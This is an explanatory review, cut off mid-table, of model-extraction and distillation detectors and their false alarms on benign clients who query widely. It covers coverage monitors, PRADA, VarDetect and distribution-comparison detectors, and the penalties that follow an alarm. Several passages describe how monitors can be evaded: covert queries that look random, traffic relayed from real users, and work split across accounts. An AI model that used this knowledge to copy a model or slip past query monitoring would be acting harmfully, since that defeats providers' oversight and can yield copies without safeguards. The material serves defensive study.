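# False-alarm rates of model-extraction detectors when legitimate clients query widely

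## Background: model extraction, query monitoring and false alarms

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model, or of some of its abilities, on answers collected by querying it. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers. A client (a person or organisation with one or more accounts) sends an input through an interface and receives an output for a small fee. The client never sees the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine every output. Each answer still carries some information about them, and with enough answers a client can build a working substitute.

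Providers therefore watch the queries they receive. A detector is a program that uses a record of queries to judge whether somebody is copying the model. Some detectors treat wide exploration of the possible inputs as a sign of copying. Benign clients, those who are not extracting anything, may also explore widely, for instance when a company tries a model on many kinds of task before buying. An alarm on a benign client is a false alarm.

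### How answers become a copy

The simplest case takes three queries. Suppose a lender sells predictions from a logistic regression, a common model that weighs the features of an input and returns a probability. With two features, x₁ and x₂, the model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

and the secret consists of the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. The log-odds of that probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so every answer gives the client an ordinary linear equation. The input (0, 0) returns 0.12, whose log-odds are about −2, so b is −2. The input (1, 0) returns 0.27, about −1 in log-odds, so w₁ is 1. The input (0, 1) returns 0.73, about +1, so w₂ is 3. The client now has the whole model and need never pay for another prediction.

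Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the same arithmetic works for any number of features, so a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Their test models of this type took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's price at the time, this cost less than ten cents, and the copies made the same predictions as the originals on every input tested. Models without such a simple equation take more queries. The researchers trained a copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters on 11,125 answers, and it agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. They also used 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy two decision trees, models that sort inputs into regions by a series of yes-or-no splits, from the commercial service BigML.

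An obvious defence is to return only the predicted category and withhold the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries raise the copier's bill and leave a much longer record, which is one reason to monitor queries.

Copying a more complicated model takes queries from more of the input space, the set of all possible inputs. The three queries to the lender's model could have come from almost anywhere in that space. A decision tree, however, divides the space into regions and has a separate answer for each, so a copier who never queries a region can only guess the tree's answer there.

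Extraction of language models is usually called distillation, a general term for training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, which laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses "adversarial distillation" to mean the "systematic and unauthorized" use of one model's answers or reasoning to build or improve another. This definition depends partly on authorisation, but the text of a query need not reveal whether the client is authorised or what its purpose is.

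The reasons for monitoring queries have changed somewhat as models have changed. Tramèr and colleagues worried first about money, because a provider that trains models cheaply and earns its return on later predictions loses that return once a client has a copy. A copy can also leak private training data, and a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can learn what will get through. For large language models, Anthropic adds the safety argument that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons.

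### Three families of detector

One family of detectors measures coverage, the share of the input space that a client's queries have reached. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) presents an early example for decision trees. For each client and each region of the tree, the monitor stores the smallest box that contains the client's queries there. It warns the model's owner when the total volume of the boxes, as a percentage of the total volume of the regions, passes a limit. This method isn't useful for raw text and images, but a detector can use an encoder to map each input to a vector of numbers, with similar inputs close together, and measure coverage in that embedding space.

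Distance-shape detectors examine how a client's queries are spaced rather than how much of the input space they cover. For each new query, the detector computes the distance to the client's nearest earlier query, then tests whether the collected distances follow the roughly bell-shaped distribution that its designers expect from natural inputs. Algorithmically generated queries, which are often made by altering earlier ones, tend to produce a different shape. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) is one such detector, and later work often uses it as a point of comparison.

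The remaining detectors compare current traffic with past benign traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embed a batch of incoming queries and a batch of old benign ones and compute the maximum mean discrepancy between them. This statistic adds the average similarity between queries within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity across the two. It is close to zero when both batches come from the same source and grows as they diverge. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applies the idea to groups of accounts and looks for one whose queries are jointly more unusual than those of any group in earlier weeks.

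Query breadth affects these families of detectors to different degrees. A coverage detector penalises it directly. A detector that compares current traffic with past traffic flags a wide-ranging client (a benign client whose queries spread over a large part of the input or embedding space) only if the client's mix of queries differs enough from the usual mix. It may flag a benign client with one narrow, unfamiliar interest just as easily.

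### Scores, thresholds and the two rates

Every detector reduces its evidence to a score, a number that rises with suspicion, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The decision unit is the thing being scored. Kesarwani and colleagues normally score a single user. Liu and colleagues score a window of traffic (1,500 queries in their main tests), which may come from one account or many. Khilar scores a week of a provider's traffic.

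Two rates then describe how well the detector does:

- false-alarm rate = benign units that raise an alarm ÷ all benign units
- detection rate = extraction units that raise an alarm ÷ all extraction units

The false-alarm rate is also called the false-positive rate, and the detection rate is also called the true-positive rate or power. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes merely because extraction becomes more or less common.

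The counts below are invented. They describe a hypothetical provider that has 1,000 benign accounts and 10 extracting ones, scores each account by its coverage, and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold (coverage) | Benign accounts with an alarm | False-alarm rate | Extracting accounts with an alarm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 8 of 10 | 80% |
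| 70% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 30% to 70% spares 98 benign accounts and lets six extractors through. No setting in the table is right in itself; the choice depends on what a missed extractor costs and what a false alarm costs. It does follow that a detection rate means little until one knows the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a detector that raises an alarm on everybody detects every extractor. (Even at the middle setting, 20 of the 28 alarms fall on benign accounts, because extractors are so rare.)

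A legitimate client's risk of being wrongly suspected depends as much on the detector's decision unit as on the false-alarm percentage. For a provider with 100,000 benign accounts, a false-alarm rate of 1% per account means 1,000 accounts wrongly flagged. Khilar's target is also 1%, but of weeks without a campaign, or about one false alarm every two years. Each alarm comes with a list of suspect accounts, so it may affect several clients at once.

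Calibration means setting the threshold from benign traffic so that false alarms stay at a chosen nominal rate. This is usually the practical way to set a threshold because, as Liu and colleagues point out, providers typically have plenty of past traffic but no labelled examples of extraction. The provider scores many benign units and sets the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of them exceeds. In the example, a provider that wanted a 2% rate would set the threshold at the score that 20 of the 1,000 benign accounts exceed.

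The false-alarm rate a provider gets can be well above or below the nominal rate. Liu and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores, which would suggest 5% false alarms, but measured 0.3% on held-out benign queries. In Khilar's study, thresholds set once on early weeks, at a nominal 1%, produced alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign. Calibration assumes that future benign clients will resemble past ones, but ordinary traffic changes over time.

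A calibrated false-alarm rate is an average over all the benign traffic, so a provider that looks only at this rate can miss that it is stopping many of its wide-ranging clients. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 benign accounts in the table are wide-ranging, and that 18 of the 20 false alarms at the middle threshold fall on them. The overall false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the rate is 45% for the wide-ranging accounts and about 0.2% for the rest.

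### What a false alarm does to a client

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the provider does after it. The mildest response is a review by staff. Khilar's monitor, for example, is meant to give them a short list of accounts to examine. The client may never hear of the review, and most of the burden falls on the staff who read the cases.

Other responses affect the client directly. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists limiting access and deliberately perturbing outputs, alongside monitoring, among the measures providers can take. One way to limit access is throttling, which caps how many queries an account may send in a given time and so delays a large job or makes it impractical. Degraded answers are arguably worse, because the client may not notice them. A company evaluating a model across hundreds of tasks would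 record a lower accuracy than the model's true accuracy, and might choose a supplier based on that figure. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". If a provider applies such a safeguard only to clients it suspects, how well it avoids harming legitimate customers depends on the false-alarm rate of its detector.

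A ban is the heaviest penalty. After OpenAI closed a wave of accounts in November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that users stood to lose prompts saved in their chat histories, the context of unfinished projects, and material they owed to their own customers. Some said they had only ever used their accounts for themselves. The outlet could not establish why OpenAI had closed the accounts, so nobody can count these cases as false alarms by an extraction detector. It also described an earlier case in which OpenAI took 11 days to restore a security researcher's account and apologise. The stated ground for that ban was "Cyber Abuse", which was unrelated to extraction, but the case gives some idea of how long a mistake can last.

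Mistakes may also spread from one account to others. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese press report, OpenAI closes entire networks of linked accounts together, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week. If the provider links accounts wrongly, a benign client can lose its account because of someone else's queries.

Given these penalties, a provider needs a signal that extractors give off and benign clients mostly do not. Breadth of querying is a plausible but uncertain candidate. A full copy of a complicated model needs answers from all over its input space, which suggests that extractors would query widely. But benign clients can resemble extractors, as in Khilar's example of a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts. Extractors can also query narrowly. Anthropic describes distillation traffic as massive volume "concentrated in a few areas". This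 raises the questions of whether breadth separates extractors from benign clients and how one would know.

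## Argument and theory: why measuring coverage flags legitimate breadth

Researchers have proposed detectors that treat broad querying as suspicious since at least 2017, when Kesarwani and colleagues designed a monitor for cloud companies that host other firms' models. They knew of no earlier system that warned a model's owner about copying. For each client, the monitor computes an "extraction status", a percentage meant to estimate how much of the model the client could rebuild from the answers received so far, and compares it with a threshold the owner chooses.

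A detector can compute the status by estimating what the answers a client receives would teach a copier, or by measuring how much of the input space the client's queries enclose. Both methods describe the client's opportunity to copy the model without using any evidence about whether the client is trying to. Most of the theoretical case against coverage detectors follows from this lack of evidence about intent.

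### Grading a tree trained on the client's queries

The first strategy requires the model's owner to give the monitor a validation set S, a sample of labelled inputs that resembles the training data. The monitor trains its own decision tree on the client's queries and the model's answers, as a copier would, and then measures how well the tree sorts S into classes.

The grade uses entropy, which is zero when every example in a set belongs to one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. If pᵢ is the share of S in class i, then

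Entropy(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A tree T divides S among its leaves, the end regions that each carry one answer. With Sₗ for the examples that land in leaf l, the tree's information gain is the entropy it removes:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) × Entropy(Sₗ)

The client's status compares the tree trained on the client's queries, Tᵤ, with the owner's original tree, Tₒ:

status = 100 × IG(S, Tᵤ) / IG(S, Tₒ)

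Suppose a model has two features, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and answers A when x is below 0.5 and B otherwise. The validation set holds 50 examples of each class, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the owner's tree removes all of it. A client queries (0.05, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.95), which return A, and (0.55, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.95), which return B. An ordinary tree-training program would split halfway between the closest A and B values of x, at 0.5, so the client's status is 100% after four queries.

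In one sense this result is right, since four answers are enough to rebuild such a simple model. But someone who sent the same four queries to check that the service was working would get the same status.

The choice of validation set also matters because S resembles the training data, so clients score highly when their queries are both plentiful and typical. A bank that submits every loan application it receives may fit that description better than a copier who makes up random inputs. Kesarwani and colleagues found that trees trained on random queries did well on some datasets and poorly on others, which they attributed to differences between the random inputs and the training data.

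### Measuring the volume that the queries enclose

Storing every query and retraining trees is expensive, so the second strategy stores only each client's box in each leaf, as the smallest and largest value of every feature. The monitor multiplies a box's ranges to get a volume, adds up the volumes for leaves that give the same answer, and divides by the total volume of that class:

volume of leaf i = Πⱼ (maxᵢⱼ − minᵢⱼ)

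share of class c = (sum of the volumes of the leaves in c) / (total volume of c)

status = 100 × Σ_c p_c × (share of class c)

Here p_c is the probability that a training example belongs to class c, so the common classes count for more.

The boxes make sense for a decision tree because each leaf is itself a box. If two queries land in the same leaf, so does every input in the box they span, and the client knows that all of those inputs get the same answer. BigML's service returned a leaf identifier with each answer, so a client could tell which queries had landed in the same leaf. A neural network may give a different answer somewhere between two queries that got the same one, because its boundaries can curve between them.

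The four queries from the earlier example enclose a box in each half of the square. Each box is 0.4 wide and 0.9 high, so its area is 0.36. Each half has an area of 0.5, so the client has covered 72% of each class. If the two classes are equally likely, the status is 72%.

The update rule can only lower a minimum or raise a maximum. A client's status therefore never falls, and the longer an account stays open, the more chances it has to reach an extreme value on each feature. Two clients with identical habits can end up on different sides of the threshold because one has been a customer longer.

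The same arithmetic gives much smaller volumes when a model has many features. Suppose a model has 37 features, as the largest model in the 2017 tests did, and a client's queries span 0.9 of the available range on every one. The enclosed volume is 0.9³⁷, or about 2% of the region. To match the 72% of the small example, the queries would have to span 99.1% of the range on all 37 features. If one feature never varies, such as an interest rate that a bank offers to all its applicants, the volume is zero however widely the other 36 vary. Small changes in range also have a large effect, since widening every range from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the volume from 2% to 15%.

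Measured coverage also depends on the number of queries. If n queries fall uniformly at random in a region, with all features independent, the average range on each feature is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the region's width. The box spanned by these ranges has an average volume, as a share of the region's volume, equal to that fraction raised to the power of the number of features.

| Queries in the region | Average range per feature | Average volume, 2 features | Average volume, 37 features |
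|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 36% | below 0.001% |
| 19 | 90% | 81% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 93% |

On these assumptions, average coverage passes a 50% threshold after about 6 queries to the two-feature model and about 107 queries to the other. A threshold that suits one model is therefore of little use for another. These figures are only a rough guide, because real inputs are less evenly spread than assumed and filling every leaf of a large tree takes many queries. Still, they suggest that a busy client can reach high coverage without choosing any query for its breadth.

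### What the 2017 experiments measured

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four decision trees hosted by BigML. The largest dataset had 191,283 tax records and 51 possible answers, and the smallest had 412 responses to a survey about how people like their steak cooked. Every simulated client was an extractor that used either random queries from across the input space or the path-finding method Tramèr and colleagues devised for decision trees.

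The researchers compared each extractor's status with the accuracy of the copy it could train. The status from the volume strategy followed that accuracy fairly closely. The status from the information-gain strategy was higher than the accuracy at first, because the monitor's tree learned more from the path-finding queries than the extractor's own method did. The researchers also scored groups of clients. In one test with path-finding extractors, the status after 1,000 queries each was 28% for one client, 51% for three together and 69% for five.

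This is reasonable evidence that the status rises as an extractor learns. But none of the simulated clients was benign, so the experiments cannot provide a false-alarm rate and are little help in choosing a threshold. To catch the lone extractor at 1,000 queries, an owner would need a threshold below 28%, and the experiments do not show how many ordinary customers would be above that.

The researchers suggested that a provider could use the status to price queries as well as to issue warnings. A wide-ranging client might then pay more than a narrow client for the same number of answers, without ever being accused.

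### The objection from legitimate exploration

In *PRADA*, which introduced a detector based on the spacing of queries, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) noted that nobody had evaluated the earlier monitor's false-alarm rate. They thought it might be high because a legitimate client "can genuinely explore large areas of the input space", but they gave no measurement or example of such a client. Although they were promoting a rival method, the objection doesn't depend on their motives, and it can be made more exact.

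Suppose 4% of benign accounts have more coverage than the median extractor. A threshold that catches at least half of the extractors can't be higher than the median extractor's coverage, so it must also flag that 4%. For a provider with 100,000 benign accounts, this means at least 4,000 false alarms. Calibration can't remove the overlap, because it only moves the threshold.

The objection's importance therefore depends on how many benign clients query as widely as extractors do. If almost none do, coverage is a good signal and the objection matters little in practice.

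### Which benign clients query widely

Evaluation is probably the most familiar case. A company choosing between models runs each on a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs, and benchmarks of general ability deliberately cover many subjects. Khilar lists evaluation scripts among the ordinary sources of coordinated traffic and tells providers to expect alarms from evaluation pipelines. The company may later run regression tests, which repeat an old set of inputs after an update to check that nothing has broken. Under the volume strategy, the first run of the tests sets the client's status, and identical later runs don't change it because they can't widen any range. The status doesn't fall between runs, so one thorough test can leave an account over the threshold permanently.

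Other clients query widely because they need to score a whole population. Kesarwani and colleagues mention an insurance firm whose model predicts which customers are eligible for cover. A broker who ran all their customers through such a model would send every unusual combination of age, income and medical history on file. Because extreme values set the ranges, a few unusual customers would raise the broker's status more than thousands of typical ones.

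A population can also consist of chemical compounds. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) explain in *Covert Learning* that drug discovery begins with a search through a massive space of compounds for one that is active. They have laboratory experiments in mind, but a company that screened compounds with a paid prediction service would have the same reason to search widely, because it wouldn't know in advance where the active compounds were.

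Indexing a library has a similar effect. A search tool for pictures or documents compares embeddings to find the items closest to a user's request. The client builds the index by sending every item to the encoder once. A museum's coin collection might occupy a small part of the embedding space, but a general picture archive would spread over much of it. Indexing matters most for defences such as B4B, which penalises coverage of the embedding space itself.

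Auditors query widely because a narrow audit would miss what they are looking for. A fairness audit, for example, checks whether a model treats groups of people differently, so it needs queries about people in each group. In one illustration from *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the auditor begins with 1,000 candidate models, and the answers reduce the uncertainty by about 5.64 bits. That leaves about 20 candidates, which suggests that an honest auditor can learn a lot about the model.

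The same paper proves that finding a small set of these cross-group queries that would be enough to identify any model is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This limits what a dishonest auditor could do with the audit queries. But it doesn't prevent false alarms, because a coverage detector would register the spread of the queries whether or not they were enough to copy the model.

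Clients who want explanations are harder to classify. An adviser to a rejected loan applicant might look for the smallest change that would turn the refusal into an approval, called a counterfactual explanation. To understand the model as a whole, the adviser would repeat the search for many different applicants. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares extraction to a robot mapping an unfamiliar space with a limited line of sight and as little travel as possible, and the adviser's repeated searches would produce much the same map of the model.

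One way to explain a neural network is to fit a decision tree that imitates it. Juuti and colleagues count work of this kind among the non-adversarial ways to extract information from a network, though the methods they list need access to the network's internals. An outside client would have to fit the tree to the network's answers instead, which would produce a copy of sorts. Whether that client counts as benign may depend entirely on what the provider has agreed to.

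Some accounts also carry the queries of many people. Kesarwani and colleagues name application developers among the customers of hosted models, and a developer's account may pass on requests from everyone who uses the application. Each user may have narrow interests, such as tax or knitting, but the account's queries cover the interests of all its users. Resellers who offer access to a model under their own name are in the same position.

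This last group resembles a known kind of extraction. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of campaigns that relayed real users' requests, and argues that no monitor that uses only queries can separate relayed traffic from those users' own traffic if the two have the same statistical distribution. A monitor that flagged relays would presumably flag many honest resellers too.

The list makes the objection plausible but doesn't give a false-alarm rate. To estimate one, a provider would need to know how many clients of each kind it has and how widely they query. Many benign clients surely have narrow needs, such as a shop that uses a model to answer questions about its own products.

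### When a benign group behaves exactly like the extractors

A detector might combine coverage with other features of the queries to try to tell an evaluator from an extractor. Khilar proves a limit that applies to every such detector. Each decision covers a week of traffic. Suppose that in any given week there is a probability p that a benign group appears whose queries have exactly the same joint distribution as those of an extraction campaign and are independent of everybody else's. Then a test with a false-alarm rate of at most a has a detection rate of at most a/p.

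The proof takes only a few steps. Under these assumptions, a week with a campaign looks exactly like a benign week in which the matching group has appeared, so the test must raise an alarm equally often in both. The probability of an alarm in a week with the matching group is

P(alarm and group) / P(group) ≤ P(alarm) / p ≤ a/p

and the detection rate is the same quantity.

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and a matching group appears in 10% of benign weeks, the detection rate can't exceed 10%. Out of 1,000 benign weeks, 100 contain the group, and a 1% rate allows 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 fall in those 100 weeks, the test raises an alarm in only 10% of them, and it does no better when the group is a real campaign. By the same calculation, catching 90% of campaigns would require a false-alarm rate of at least 9%.

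If the matching group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the bound is 100% or more and no longer restricts a test with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the alarm probability is still the same for the benign group as for the campaign. A detector that catches 90% of campaigns therefore also raises an alarm in 90% of the weeks when the benign group appears, even though the group's rarity keeps the overall false-alarm rate low.

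The same reasoning applies to single accounts. If 4% of benign accounts match the extractors exactly and the provider tolerates false alarms on 2% of benign accounts, it can catch at most half of the extractors.

An exact match is a strong assumption for a complete record of queries. An evaluator may repeat a public test set, keep office hours or stop after a day, and a good detector could use any of these patterns. If the match is only approximate, the limit on the detection rate rises from a/p to a/p + d, where d is the largest gap, over all possible tests, between the alarm probability for the campaign and for the benign group. A gap of 5 percentage points would raise the 10% limit to 15%.

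However, the assumption is much weaker for a detector that uses only coverage. The benign group's queries can be about completely different things from the extractors' and arrive at different times, as long as their coverage has the same distribution. The fewer features a detector uses, the more benign clients will match an extractor on all of them. Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature on which campaigns and benign groups differ. Coverage might be such a feature for one provider's clients but not for another's.

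### Searching for the most suspicious group

A copier can divide the work among several accounts, so monitors often search for a suspicious group. Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor looks for the k clients who together know the most about the model. Trying every combination takes too long, so it starts with the highest-scoring client and repeatedly adds whichever client raises the group's score most. The search finds a highest-scoring group even when no client is copying the model.

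Combining clients can create coverage that none of them has alone. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose one client sends (0.05, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.05), and an unrelated client sends (0.45, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.95). Each client has only one query in each half of the square, so each has a status of 0%. If the monitor merges their records by taking the lower minimum and the higher maximum, their joint status is 72%.

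False alarms also become more likely as the number of possible groups grows. Suppose that each of m benign groups has a small probability q of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, or roughly m × q. With only one group to score, the provider can keep false alarms to 1% of weeks by setting q at 1%. With 100 groups, q must be about 0.01%, and with 10,000 groups, about 0.0001%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold has to rise from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to 3.7 and then to 4.8. A campaign that would easily exceed the threshold for a few groups may fall below the threshold needed for many.

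A set of 1,000 accounts contains more than 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these groups overlap, so their scores aren't independent, and the correction needed for searching them all is smaller than the formula suggests. Khilar derives a similar formula for independent groups but reports that real data contradicted it for one score, whose threshold stayed flat as the number of accounts grew. That score is a ratio computed within each group, so the effect of population size largely cancels out. Khilar keeps the formula only as a qualitative guide.

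Joint coverage has no such protection, because adding a client to a group can raise the group's coverage but never lower it, and coverage cannot exceed 100%. As a provider considers larger groups among more clients, the benign group with the highest coverage tends to approach 100%, eventually leaving no room for a threshold above it. A few clients with wide-ranging queries would speed this up, since the search would pick them first.

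### Karchmer's theorem on observational defences

The limits described so far depend on how benign clients behave. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asks whether any observational defence, roughly one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, could come with a mathematical guarantee. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, so a failure of completeness is a false alarm. It is sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from rebuilding the model, so a failure of soundness is a missed extractor.

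Karchmer first argues that a defence that is both complete and sound could offer provable security. Some models are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. If a defence could force every client to behave as if it were only collecting random examples, the difficulty of learning from them would protect such a model.

The main theorem shows that this hope fails for any machine-learning model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness.

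That assumption concerns Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of recovering a secret string of n bits from noisy examples. Each example consists of a random n-bit string and one extra bit, which records whether the number of places where that string and the secret both have a 1 is odd or even. Without noise, a little more than n examples would usually be enough to find the secret by ordinary linear algebra. But a fixed share of the recorded bits are wrong, and nobody knows which. The obvious solution, given in lecture notes from MIT (2026), is to try all 2ⁿ possible secrets, which takes about 10³⁰ attempts for n = 100. The subexponential form of the assumption is that the problem remains infeasible even for algorithms with far more than polynomial time, though less than it takes to try every secret.

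The theorem builds on earlier work by Canetti and Karchmer, who proved under the same assumption that a client can learn a decision tree through queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from uniformly random ones. They cited the 2017 monitor and PRADA as examples of these defences.

This result has the same structure as the a/p limit. If an extractor's queries look uniformly random, a defence must treat it the same way as a benign client who really does send random inputs, perhaps to test how the model handles odd data. The defence must either admit both or stop both. A coverage monitor with a low threshold would stop both, since random queries quickly spread across the space. It would preserve soundness against this extractor but give up completeness for a wide-ranging client. The theorem allows this trade-off but rules out a defence that achieves both soundness and completeness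 in this case.

The implications for ordinary traffic are much less clear. Uniformly random inputs are rare in everyday use, where features are correlated (such as a customer's age and years of employment) and most combinations of values never occur. A provider whose benign clients never sent random inputs could block such inputs without affecting those clients. Karchmer extends the covert method to a wider family of distributions, in which each feature still varies independently of the rest, but only for simpler models whose answers depend on a small number of features. This setting still differs considerably from a bank's correlated records or users' conversations with a language model.

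The theorem also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for any particular detector or show that real extractors use such methods. Its guarantee concerns how difficulty grows as models get larger, so the owner of one 37-feature model can't use it to estimate how much protection to expect. It applies only to defences that classify clients by their queries alone. It doesn't cover other evidence a provider might check, such as who pays for an account or which accounts share a device.

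## Experiments with simulated clients: detectors that raise an alarm

To measure a detector's false-alarm rate, researchers have to run it on benign clients and count the alarms. Academic researchers rarely have a provider's logs, so most simulate the clients. One program sends a model images from a public dataset, and another sends the queries an extractor would use. The researchers know which program is which, so they can count false alarms and missed attacks exactly. But they also have to decide what a benign client would send, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

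Most of the detectors in these experiments examine how a client's queries are spaced, or how closely they resemble the model's training data, rather than measuring coverage. The experiments are therefore mostly indirect evidence about clients that query widely. The main exception is a 2023 test of Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor on benign queries.

### How PRADA decides

PRADA is based on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between a benign client's queries to follow much the same pattern, and the distances between an extractor's altered images to cluster at a few values.

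The detector keeps a separate record for each client and handles a new image in five steps:

1. The model predicts the image's class, say "stop sign". The detector measures the distance from the new image to each image of that class it has stored for the client. For pictures this is the Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels.
2. It adds the smallest of these distances to a list, D.
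3. It stores the new image only if the smallest distance exceeds a limit for that class. The limit is roughly the average of the smallest distances among the stored images, minus one standard deviation. The stored images are the "growing set". Near-duplicates stay out of the set, which saves memory, but their distances still go into D.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, the detector leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and computes a statistic, W, from the rest.
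5. It raises an alarm if W is below the threshold.

W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution:

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ reflect how a sorted sample from a normal distribution would be spaced. W is at most 1, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit. With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. If the distances are 4, 5 and 6, the numerator and denominator are both 2, so W is 1. If they are 4, 4 and 6, the numerator is still 2 but the denominator is 2.67, so W is 0.75. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it stricter.

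### PRADA's benign clients

Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 benign clients, each of which sent 6,000 randomly chosen images. Fifteen queried a model that reads handwritten digits. Five of these used images from MNIST, the model's own dataset, five used digits from the US Postal Service (USPS) dataset, and five used images of random pixels. The other fifteen queried a road-sign model with German signs from its own dataset, GTSRB, Belgian signs from the BTS dataset, or random pixels.

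The researchers cut each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted a chunk as a false alarm if PRADA raised at least one alarm in it. The rates are therefore shares of chunks, and they don't give the share of clients who would ever face an alarm. (Since PRADA waits for more than 100 distances, the first two chunks from each client can't contain one.)

| Model | Threshold for W | False-alarm rate per chunk | Extraction methods missed |
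|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.0% | none of 3 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.0% | 1 of 4 |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% | 1 of 4 |
| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out photo sequences | none of 4 |

In the last two rows, the stricter threshold has the lower false-alarm rate (0.1% against 0.6%) only because the 0.1% leaves out a group of clients that the 0.6% includes. On the same clients, a stricter threshold can't produce fewer false alarms.

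That group imitates a self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The researchers used 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each showing one sign from a decreasing distance, and submitted the sequences in five different random orders. Within a sequence, most photographs are close to an earlier one. The first photograph of the next sign is usually much further from all earlier ones. D therefore mixes many short distances with some long ones and doesn't fit a single bell curve. An extractor who alters earlier images can produce a similar mixture.

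Juuti and colleagues report that at 0.94, the sequences triggered "a large number" of false alarms. The 0.6% at 0.90 is an average, and the rate for these clients may be higher. If the average weights the four kinds of road-sign client equally, and all the false alarms came from the sequences, the rate for the sequences was 2.4%. The researchers concluded that the right threshold depends on how the model is used, and that PRADA "perhaps cannot be reliably deployed in all scenarios".

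The clients who sent random pixels had no such trouble, although their images came from all over the input space. Two random images are almost always about the same distance apart. For 28 by 28 pixel images with values between 0 and 1, that distance is about 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. So PRADA penalises uneven spacing rather than breadth itself, and a benign client can produce uneven spacing by querying narrowly or by moving from one narrow subject to the next.

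PRADA and a coverage detector can therefore disagree about the same client. Rerunning an old regression test leaves a client's coverage unchanged, but the repeated images add a series of distances at or near zero to D. A client who tests many subjects with several slightly altered images of each might trigger both detectors.

The zeros in the table also call for some caution. Juuti and colleagues plotted the false-alarm rate against the threshold for their simulated clients, then reported rates for the same clients at selected thresholds. The rate of 0.0% at 0.87 therefore partly reflects the choice of threshold. A provider would want to know the false-alarm rate at 0.87 for clients whose queries were not used to choose it.

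### VarDetect and unfamiliar classes

A client can also look suspicious because its subject matter is new. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested this with VarDetect, which compares a client's recent queries with the model's training data.

VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a distribution over 32 numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from a sample of that distribution. Pal and colleagues also trained the encoder to place the model's training images near 0 on all 32 numbers and noisy versions of those images near 5. They hoped that extractors' images would also land away from 0, though the encoder saw none in training.

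Once the encoder is ready, the monitor keeps the latest 100 queries from each client and computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the encodings of those queries and those of the training images. To save time, it compares 20 random queries with 20 random training images, repeats this 100 times with new selections, and averages the results. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

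The experiment had two kinds of benign client. One sent test images from classes the model was trained on, and the other sent images from similar classes left out of training, such as other types of road sign. Pal and colleagues used datasets of clothing, road signs and house numbers. They trained the models and autoencoders on half of the classes in each dataset and saved the other half for the second kind of client.

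| Threshold | Familiar classes | Held-out classes | Extractors |
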